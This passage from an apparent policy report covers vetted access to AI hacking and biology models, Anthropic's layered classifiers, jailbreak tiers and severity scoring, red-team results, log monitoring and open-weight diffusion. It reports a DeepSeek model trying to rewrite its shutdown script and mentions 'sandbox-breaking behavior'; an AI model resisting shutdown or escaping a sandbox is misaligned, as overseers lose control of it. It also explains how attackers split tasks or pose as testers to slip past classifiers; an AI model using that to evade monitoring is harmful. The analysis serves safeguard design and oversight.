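| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access after a further approval |

Blue members' approval makes no difference on the newest models, including Astra and everything else in its row of the table. OpenAI says it is working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue members. Until it does, an independent researcher has to choose between Astra with the ordinary safeguards and another model that refuses less.

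In August, OpenAI described both Blue and Red as available to approved individuals, but by November individuals could no longer apply for Red. Meanwhile, the models in Red had become more dangerous. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its safety framework, while GPT-5.6-Cyber was one level lower. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, the new model helped OpenAI's researchers write working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux's core code, 588 of them previously unknown. Independent checks of OpenAI's results are still limited. OpenAI nevertheless plans to offer GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports, so the extra approval looks like another case of staged release.

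### Duties, monitoring and losing access

Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not share or resell their access, or build it into a product for customers. A company that already sells a service based on OpenAI's models has to keep Daybreak in a separate project for internal work. After approval, the ordinary safeguards stay on until somebody turns Daybreak on, and an organisation can allow only particular employees to do so. This reduces the number of people who could misuse the looser settings or expose them by accident.

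Users also have to accept monitoring. In late October, OpenAI told Blue members with personal accounts that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, including its safeguards, even if they had chosen not to share it. This angered users, who worried that OpenAI would use their work to train models that competed with them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, said members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse.

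The dispute will probably return in other forms. A provider that wants to catch misuse has to monitor what its users do, and a security researcher's session may contain details of an unrepaired flaw. Organisations that have an agreement with OpenAI not to retain their data must set up Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber, so that OpenAI can still run safety checks.

Users can lose access if they fail to meet a new requirement or if OpenAI retires a model. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026, extended from 1 September, to adopt a physical security key or lose access. It will retire the API version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 1 February 2027. OpenAI's public overview of Daybreak gives no expiry date for approvals and no schedule for repeating the checks. Someone who qualified through a job on a bank's security team could keep access after leaving the bank, unless the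 bank removes them or OpenAI notices.

### Invitations to Mythos

Anthropic's method is simpler. It invited organisations it already knew to be important. Companies such as Cisco are well known, and there is no large pool of applications for an attacker to hide in. The drawback is that a capable defender Anthropic has never heard of may get no chance to make a case for access. Anthropic opened its most powerful models to more security teams in October, but it still decides who gets in.

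Approving a few organisations can give many people access. When Anthropic approves Microsoft, it relies on Microsoft to decide which employees may use the model and to stop everyone else. In spring 2026, unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview even though Anthropic was restricting it to a small group of organisations that should have been among the easiest in the world to vet. A longer list would have given Anthropic more accounts and connections to protect.

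The case also matters for the adaptation buffer, because restricted access gives defenders a head start only against attackers who lack it. A single intrusion doesn't necessarily end that head start if the provider quickly notices it and closes the account.

### Vetting biologists

OpenAI also uses trusted access for GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. The problem resembles the one in security, because the same question about a virus can come from someone developing a vaccine or someone planning an attack. But two differences from security affect how a provider should vet people.

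Mistakes may be much worse in biology, since nobody can patch a spreading virus the way they can patch software. A provider can therefore justify turning away a larger number of honest biologists to stop one dangerous applicant.

Requiring an institutional affiliation also excludes fewer useful people in biology than in software, because volunteers can maintain software at home but biologists who work on viruses need a laboratory. Those biologists usually have an employer that can confirm their work, and often colleagues who would notice an odd experiment. However, employment doesn't show what a scientist intends, and a skilled insider could use a model's help most effectively.

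### Four things a provider can check

Providers can check who a user is, who they work for, what they plan to do, and what they do once they have access. These checks catch different problems, so passing one is only weak evidence that a user would pass the others.

An identity check links an account to a real person. This makes crime riskier, because the police would know whom to look for, and makes it harder for banned users to return under another name. But the check reveals almost nothing about intentions, since a person can give their real name, have no criminal record and still be planning a first crime. It also doesn't show who will be using the account next month, which is why OpenAI now requires individuals to have security keys.

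An institution has people who can supervise the user and a reputation to lose. But it vouches for a team whose members change, and it may be careless with its accounts. A provider that relies on institutions also has little evidence for judging applicants who work alone.

Asking about purpose lets a provider approve a particular kind of work. If OpenAI approves a shop's security team to test the shop's website and the team starts probing a competitor's, it has broken the terms even though its name and employer are genuine. But applicants can lie or change their minds. A tester might find a valuable flaw during honest work and then decide to sell it. OpenAI also requires legal attestations, in which users confirm that they have permission for their work. These help to hold a liar responsible afterwards but do little to stop one who expects to avoid punishment.

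Monitoring is the only check that continues after approval, and it may catch someone using a stolen account. Help Net Security says the safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber include monitoring for actions a user is not authorised to take. According to Johnson, the model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a user makes a high-risk request. But a permitted attack can look identical to a criminal one until the provider knows who owns the target. A user can also request an attack program under an innocent pretext and later run it on a computer the provider cannot monitor.

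Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people apply, of whom ten are attackers and the rest are defenders, and that vetting rejects 90 per cent of the attackers and 5 per cent of the defenders. It keeps out nine attackers and about 500 defenders. The provider then has almost 9,500 approved accounts, one of which belongs to an attacker. If thieves take over one in every 1,000 of those accounts during a year, they gain access to nine or ten, about as many as the attackers the vetting stopped. Under these assumptions, a stricter application form would turn away more defenders and stop at most one more attacker, so the provider would do better to protect the accounts it has already approved.

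The real figures could be quite different. If hundreds of the applicants were criminals, strict vetting would matter far more. The one attacker who gets in may also be the most capable, since a state intelligence service can supply a convincing employer and career, which an ordinary thief could not do.

### Who is easy to vet, and who needs the tools

Large firms are the easiest applicants to approve because they have registered offices, security departments and lawyers who can sign an attestation. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* names partners such as Accenture, IBM, PwC, Cisco and Cloudflare, and the early users of GPT-6 Cyber include Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks. Someone who maintains a small open-source library in the evenings may have no registered office, security department or lawyer, even if thousands of companies rely on the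 library.

If the aim is to protect as many people as possible, there is a good argument for starting with large organisations, even though this treats applicants unequally. One repair to Firefox protects everyone who installs the update. OpenAI's partner programme also lets approved security companies build its specialised models into their own products and services, so a small hospital can benefit from one of those without passing Daybreak's checks itself.

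But large firms depend on the same open-source code as everyone else, and its maintainers are already struggling with the flaws that AI finds. Blue gives them some help, since it covers sorting reports and checking patches. The Red tier covers the harder step of building a working attack to find out whether a reported flaw is dangerous, but a volunteer without an approved organisation cannot apply for it. This exclusion affects more than curious researchers, because a maintainer who can't tell serious reports from trivial ones wastes time on both.

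Some researchers also object to the limits on Blue. They say the limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites TechCrunch. Their objection is reasonable if those models are good enough for the attacks in question, but it would be a poor reason to give every applicant GPT-6 Cyber if that model can do much more than the open-weight ones.

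OpenAI agrees in principle that access should be broad, writing in its description of Daybreak that advanced defensive tools "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few." It responds to the fairness objection by offering open applications, money and free work.

Anyone who meets the requirements can apply for Blue, so it is easier to enter than an invitation-based programme. The February launch included $10 million in credits, meant for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI later announced $1 billion in Daybreak credits, which International Business Times describes as a subsidy for government agencies and providers of essential services with limited resources.

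Credits make access more affordable, which matters to a town's water company, but they do not make anyone eligible. A volunteer who cannot apply for Red gains nothing from a discount on it, and the larger programme is aimed mainly at institutions. Favouring teams with a proven record makes sense for a funder but does not help newcomers get access.

OpenAI's free security work may reach volunteer maintainers more directly. One of its researchers told reporters that the company was using a significant amount of its computing power to find and patch flaws in open-source software, "fully pro bono". Maintainers don't need to be vetted to receive this help, and a good patch saves them more time than another bug report. But OpenAI chooses which projects to help, and somebody still has to review what it sends.

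The figures OpenAI has given do not show whether small applicants fare worse. TestingCatalog reported in April that the company was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and OpenAI more recently said that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. The first figure was a target. The second does not separate Blue from Red or volunteers from employees of large firms, and neither includes the number of people OpenAI turned down. Approval rates for each tier, broken down by size of organisation, would answer most of the question without identifying any applicant.

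## How is a public model limited, and how is misuse caught?

Most people who use a frontier model will never apply to an access programme and will use the public version instead. The provider has to decide what that version will do for customers it knows almost nothing about. In June 2026, Anthropic dealt with this by releasing one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, distillation, and work on building rival frontier models. Mythos 5 runs without the relevant classifiers.

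OpenAI had no such option with GPT-2, because its smaller versions were worse at everything. A novelist or an accountant using Fable 5 gets nearly all of the model's ability. But the dangerous abilities are still in the model, and only the safeguards keep the public from using them.

### The path of a request

Suppose somebody asks Fable 5 to write a working attack on a flaw in a web server. The request goes through these stages:

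1. The model may decline by itself, because Anthropic trained it to refuse dangerous requests.
2. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The probe screens all traffic.
3. If the probe flags the conversation, a separate AI model examines it. This second classifier's judgment, combined with the probe's, determines whether the system blocks the request.
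4. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model then answers instead, and a notice tells the user which model it was. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8. Customers who connect their own software through the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a transfer to the weaker model.

Anthropic trained the second classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges about hacking, and added attacks that its own automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works by itself for many steps, because these would let an attacker work at scale.

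The transfer in the last step means a mistaken block does less harm, because the user still gets an answer. It also applies the marginal-risk argument, since Anthropic is trying to prevent the harm Mythos 5 would add to what people can already do. The system card's ExploitBench test measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 reached 78 per cent of the possible milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 40 per cent. Opus 4.8 is far from harmless, but the public already had it, so transferring a hacker to it adds little to what the hacker could do before.

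One of the original safeguards, which Konwinski criticised, worsened answers without telling users. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card's description of it. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic had replaced this safeguard with a visible transfer to an Opus model.

### What a wide margin costs

Classifiers miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this group of requests the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin for Fable 5 as much larger than in any earlier launch. A wide margin catches more attacks because a disguised request has to look clearly safe to get through, but it also blocks many honest requests that don't look clearly safe.

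The burden is high because misuse is rare. Suppose Fable 5 handles a million sessions, and 100 of them are attempts at serious misuse. The detection rates in this table are invented for illustration.

| Classifier | Attacks blocked | Attacks missed | Legitimate sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin: catches 90% of attacks, blocks 1% of legitimate sessions | 90 | 10 | 9,999 |
| Wide margin: catches 99% of attacks, blocks 5% of legitimate sessions | 99 | 1 | 49,995 |
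| Better classifier: catches 99% of attacks, with 85% fewer false alarms | 99 | 1 | about 7,500 |

About one block in 112 stops an attack with the narrow margin, and about one in 506 with the wide one. Widening the margin stops nine more attacks but interrupts almost 40,000 more honest sessions, or about 4,400 for each extra attack stopped. If each interruption wastes $5 of somebody's time, each extra attack stopped costs about $22,000. That is very cheap if the attack could start a pandemic, but harder to justify for a minor break-in, especially if the people interrupted are defenders repairing their own systems.

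The real figures at launch were similar. The safeguards activated in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Most of those sessions were probably legitimate, since it is unlikely that several per cent of Anthropic's customers are criminals. Anthropic admitted in its launch announcement that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

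The average also doesn't show that blocks affect some users more than others. A person planning a holiday may never see a block, while a security engineer may see them all day. The hacking safeguards can even interrupt tasks that involve no hacking. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that, in Anthropic's own results, such interruptions caused the public Fable 5.1 to score 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks.

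As the last row of the table shows, a classifier that is better at telling the two groups apart avoids this trade-off. Building one takes time, so Anthropic launched with a crude classifier and a wide margin rather than hold back the whole model in the meantime.

### Drawing the line in software security

After the launch, Anthropic published the categories that its hacking classifiers use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
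|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by attacking it, writing working attacks, finding flaws that other public models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
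| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches, investigating a break-in | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The high-risk category includes work that many security professionals do every day. A classifier with access only to the conversation cannot check whether they have permission to test the target, so Anthropic directs them to its vetting programmes.

The rule for finding flaws is unusual because it depends on other companies' products. Fable 5 should help find a flaw if widely available models could also find it, and refuse otherwise. This fits with marginal risk and lets ordinary programmers do the most common kind of defensive work. But the line will move whenever a competitor releases a better model, even though the flaw could do just as much damage as before, which invites the "boiling frog" problem.

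The classifiers also limit how much the public release helped defenders. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle", and that defenders could keep pace once everyone could run the model on their own code. Fable 5 did not fully allow this, because its classifiers aim to block searches for the flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

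By November, Anthropic had partly closed this gap by putting the stronger model inside a narrower product. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), any business with a Claude Enterprise contract can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without passing the vetting programme. Claude Security scans a company's code for flaws and tracks whether the company fixes them. Customers with only this access can't ask the model for anything else.

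### Blocking almost all of biology

Anthropic was much stricter in biology and launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, partly because of tests on the model without safeguards. In one test, six teams had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a PhD biologist with an expert in using AI, and three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

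Only six teams took part and none worked without AI, so the result does not measure how much Mythos 5 helped. It still suggests that the model can supply some expert knowledge. AI helped novices little in the 2025 laboratory trial, but the two results are compatible because these participants already had doctorates and were writing plans. Anthropic concluded that the model probably cannot replace world-class experts in making new biological weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

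Good requests are also harder to tell from bad ones in biology than in many other fields. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocks questions about toxins would have hindered their work.

The drawbacks of the broad block were obvious at once. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of biology questions that triggered it as "sometimes comically" broad. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules with outside experts and retrained it, which cut biology-related transfers by about 85 per cent in its tests. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or homework should now be transferred far less often. Questions about virology, toxicology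 and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional drug research.

Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. The company reported the percentage by which interruptions fell, but not the percentage of dangerous requests that the classifier catches. Readers need both numbers to tell whether the classifier became more accurate or just more lenient.

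### Three sizes of jailbreak

Anthropic expects people to find ways around its safeguards and sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the safety margin, which the system blocks only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them, so an attacker can move through the steps of an attack without meeting a new obstacle at each one.

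Besides catching more attacks, the margin surrounds dangerous requests with harmless ones that the system also blocks, so somebody who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches something of little value.

This reasoning was tested in June, when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic judged it a minor jailbreak. It found that less capable public models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. The US government took the report far more seriously, and its response led Anthropic to suspend both models for over two weeks.

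Anthropic then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also interrupts routine programming more often. This wider margin may have added very little safety if Anthropic is right that the blocked behaviour was available from other models anyway.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how bad the Amazon finding was. Anthropic therefore began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale that uses four criteria to rate the severity of jailbreaks involving cyberattacks.

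| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works for a single flaw | It works across many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

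The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak stays at CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

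The scale would have helped in June by making both sides argue about the same questions. But it gives a lower score to a technique that only one criminal group knows, because others can't easily obtain it, even though the secrecy also means that nobody is fixing the problem. Reviewers can correct for this by raising the level, but only if they already know about the technique. The company whose product has the problem may also do the scoring, and the draft names no independent body to settle disagreements.

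In late November 2026, almost five months after publishing the scale, Anthropic still described it as an early draft. The company has promised to start countering the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and to notify the government of significant ones. It also invites researchers to report jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service that runs reporting programmes.

### Who tested the safeguards?

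The main public results for Fable 5 come from June 2026.

| Tester | Date and effort | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff and outside bug hunters | Before 9 June, over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, using ExploitBench | Before 9 June, 410 test runs | The safeguards flagged 407 | Anthropic |
| Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher | Launch week, attack tasks with many steps | Opus 4.8 took over every turn | O'Reilly |
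| Amazon researchers | By 12 June, effort not stated | A bypass that Anthropic considers minor | Anthropic |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department | By 30 June, effort not stated | "Extraordinarily strong" safeguards, both before and after the new classifier | Anthropic |

A thousand hours is about half a year's work for one person. If attackers succeeded at random and at a constant rate, a thousand hours without a universal jailbreak would still be compatible with an average of one every 330 hours or so. Skilled attackers don't work at random, and an hour of expert testing is worth more than an hour of amateur testing. But a product with very many users can easily face a thousand hours of attacks in a day.

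The 407 flagged runs show that the classifiers recognise attack work when nobody is hiding it, but are weaker evidence of how well the classifiers detect disguised attacks. The flag also came after an average of 27 turns, so the model often worked for a while before the system intervened.

O'Reilly's result is useful because he had no stake in the product. He told Information Age, in *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*, that the safeguard held "under sustained, multi-turn agentic pressure". In the same article, Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger predicted that it would fail against "even the laziest adversary". The June tests do not support a claim that strong, but they covered only the first few weeks.

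CAISI is an official body, but the public has only Anthropic's account of its verdict, which gives no success rate or description of the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the hacking safeguards before the launch. Anthropic concluded from all the evidence that the safeguards were extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break.

Official testing has since been less regular. In September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British institute had no part in testing Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. The institute did test the next version, 5.2, as did METR and Frontier Design, two organisations that evaluate AI systems. They examined the underlying model, so their tests did not necessarily cover the safeguards that the public version relies on.

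### The safeguards in November 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The design is the same as in June, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the two as one underlying model. Opus 4.8 answers the hacking requests that Fable 5.2 blocks, and the newer Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests.

In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, including drops of about 60 per cent for hacking and 40 per cent for biology. The company says that the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, this matches the last row of the earlier table, where a better classifier bothers fewer people without missing more attacks. Customers can confirm from their own experience that they are blocked less often, but only adversarial testing can confirm that the classifier misses no more attacks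 than before.

Anthropic also limited version 5.2 during training by holding back its progress in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Help Net Security reports that the model is roughly level with Opus 5.5 in these areas. Nobody can jailbreak a model into using a skill it lacks. But Fable and Mythos share their weights, so this limit also applies to vetted customers, and Anthropic cannot lift it for a particular user.

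OpenAI restricts its public models in a similar way, but its published figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI's test of the Daybreak levels measured how many advanced hacking requests get through, while Anthropic's figures for 5.2 measure how often the safeguards interrupt people. To judge which company has the better safeguards, a customer or regulator would need both measures from each, on the same set of requests.

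### Thirty days of records

Classifiers check one conversation at a time, in real time. Some misuse is visible only across many conversations, so Anthropic also keeps records. Since 9 June, it has required customers of its most capable models to let it store their requests and the model's answers for 30 days. It already stored them for users of its consumer apps. The rule mainly affected businesses with "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic kept nothing.

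Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that may show up only when automated systems compare many requests. The use of stolen passwords may also show up only this way. If a bank's account suddenly starts sending requests at a different hour and for a different purpose, each request may look normal on its own.

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

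When reviewers confirm misuse, the company can restrict or ban the account. It has also promised the US government that it will report significant patterns of misuse. A ban takes effect immediately, but the person may come back under another name or move to another provider. A report to the authorities can lead to an arrest if the person lives somewhere the police can reach.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude through their cloud services, which complicates monitoring. If they kept no records, anyone could avoid monitoring by buying from them, so the 30-day rule applies on every platform. Records from Amazon's Bedrock service stay with Amazon, and records from Google's service stay with Google. Businesses therefore don't have to trust another company with their data, but a campaign could be harder to piece together if the attacker has accounts with more than one reseller.

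### GTG-1002

The best-known case in which monitoring caught a serious attack predates all of these rules. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

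The attackers divided the operation into small technical tasks and presented it as legitimate security testing. Each task could look ordinary, and the model's trained refusals failed to stop the attackers. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September from its pattern of activity. Over the next ten days, the company worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic detected it.

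By then the group had broken into a small number of its targets. Monitoring came too late to prevent those intrusions, though a warning could still help the organisations limit the damage. Monitoring may have protected some of the other targets.

The account comes from Anthropic, which published few technical details that outsiders could use to check it. One detected campaign also doesn't show how many went undetected. The case is still a good reason to keep records, because a system that assessed each request and then discarded it could not have found a pattern across them.

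Fable 5's classifiers might have stopped such a campaign earlier, since Anthropic trained them with long autonomous tasks in mind and they can act within a session. But attackers would adapt to them, and a state agency has time to do so.

### Who pays in privacy

Monitoring requires a provider to store the conversations of many innocent people to find the few who misuse the model. A law firm's requests may contain privileged documents, and a drug company's may contain confidential safety reports. Rules in many industries limit who may see such material, regardless of what the provider promises about its reviewers.

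On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business can keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems still search the records for signs of misuse, but any warning goes to the business, and no Anthropic employee needs to read them. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that these customers were a self-selected group of large buyers.

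This arrangement suits the threat a bank worries about most, a thief or an employee misusing its account, because the bank wants to know and its security team will act. It works much less well if the customer is the wrongdoer, since the wrongdoer then receives the warning. Anthropic limits this risk by choosing who is eligible.

In November, the system was still in a private trial with customers such as Stripe and Salesforce. Until it is ready, eligible businesses may use the Fable models with zero data retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The real-time classifiers still apply to these businesses, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception. But Anthropic currently does not monitor some of its largest customers over time, although it described such monitoring as necessary in June. People with ordinary accounts cannot opt out of this monitoring.

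Even complete records may not reveal a harmful project that somebody has divided into harmless-looking parts. Suppose a classifier would flag a direct request for the whole project 99 per cent of the time, but flags a request for each of its ten parts only 1 per cent of the time. If the detections are independent, the chance that it flags at least one part is less than 10 per cent. Comparing requests over several weeks can raise the chance of catching the project, because the parts may look suspicious together.

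A project can take many months, though, which is longer than the 30 days for which records are kept, and keeping them longer would further reduce everyone else's privacy. Somebody may also split the work among several providers so that each sees only part of it. Providers could share information about suspicious customers, but then if one wrongly suspected an honest researcher, all the others might too.

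## What happens when comparable models can be downloaded?

All of Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring depends on a provider running the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computers, where no classifier checks the requests and there is no account to ban. Restrictions on hosted models can therefore keep an ability from attackers only until they can download a model with the same ability.

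### Copies cannot be recalled

Publishing weights is irreversible because the developer cannot delete the copies others have downloaded. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model eventually disappeared from its official download page, but copies still circulate widely.

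A hosted provider can also repair its mistakes, as Anthropic did when it trained a new classifier after Amazon's researchers got around the old one. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

Classifiers are separate programs on the provider's computers, so they don't come with the download. Refusals trained into the model do come with it, but anyone who has the weights can train them out, which Transformer calls trivial. In a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12 per cent of cases with the provider's safeguards on and 40 per cent with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The test measured the model's own behaviour, not whether it would help criminals, but it shows why results from a hosted service can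 be misleading about a downloaded copy.

Many people cannot afford the computers that a very large model needs, but this only partly limits misuse because other companies can run the model for them. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification, so cloud companies could sell access to it without involving DeepSeek, as Inc. Russia points out. Some may add their own safeguards, but a criminal can look for a company that doesn't.

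### Why people want the weights anyway

The same loss of control also has benefits. DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up academic research and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. A researcher with the weights can study the model's internal activations and repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas a company that hosts the model may have changed or retired it by then.

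Privacy is another benefit. A hospital that runs its own copy can analyse patient records without sending them to anyone, including a provider that might store its requests for 30 days. Companies can also adapt the model to their own work, and competing hosts can push prices down.

A local copy also protects its users from decisions by the provider or a government. Nobody can secretly make its answers worse, and it keeps working if a government objects to the product. Businesses that relied on Fable 5 had no such protection in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended it for over two weeks.

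This independence is incomplete, since somebody still has to train the next model. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, note that worldwide adoption of Chinese open-weight models may change which countries rely on which others for technology. Many Russian developers, for example, adapt Chinese models and would have fewer to choose from if the best ones were no longer open, according to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*.

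No one can keep these benefits from people who would misuse them. An extortionist running a local copy gets the same privacy as the hospital.

### Falling costs help followers and leaders

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained why dangerous abilities tend to spread even though the leading developers stay ahead. They start from two trends: computing gets cheaper, and better algorithms get more out of it. Together these reduce the cost of training a model to any given level of performance.

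The fall in cost has two effects. More developers can afford a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. Each developer can reach a higher level with the same money, which it calls the performance effect. Suppose a model that can find serious browser flaws costs $800 million to train today, and that the cost halves every year.

| Years from now | Cost of training the same model | Effective computing that $800 million buys |
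|---|---|---|
| 0 | $800 million | 1 times today's |
| 3 | $100 million | 8 times today's |
| 6 | $12.5 million | 64 times today's |

After six years, hundreds of organisations might be able to afford the original ability, while the richest have something much better. The biggest spenders will therefore usually discover dangerous abilities first. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that those developers should test for such abilities and share what they learn, and that governments should prepare for them to become widely available.

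How much the leaders' advantage protects people depends on the threat. A better model helps defenders against hackers who have a weaker one, but it does little to stop an amateur who can learn from a downloaded model how to make a dangerous biological virus.

A follower may also pay far less than the table suggests, because it can use published methods, start from another developer's open-weight model, or train on the outputs of a leader's model.

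### How far behind are open-weight models?

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how long open-weight models took to match each leading score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average lag was about three months. A year earlier, Epoch had estimated a lag of about a year, based on individual benchmarks and the amount of computing used in training.

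The UK's AI Security Institute looked specifically at cyber tasks and estimated four to seven months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports several estimates from autumn 2026.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models and best models overall, on a general index | About 3 months on average |
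| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight models and the frontier, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | One Chinese model, GLM 5.3, and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, after the November computing rule | Chinese and Western models, if current restrictions work | Up to 9 months |

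The last figure is speculation about the future. The others compare different things, so the table cannot show that the lag doubled in a year. Tom's Hardware also cites the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the added tests.

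The average lag between frontier and downloadable models is a poor guide to how long defenders have. They need to know when the first downloadable model will reach a particular ability, which may be much earlier than the average suggests. Epoch found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap had ranged from four to 14 months. A model can also be well behind on general tests but close to the frontier at hacking.

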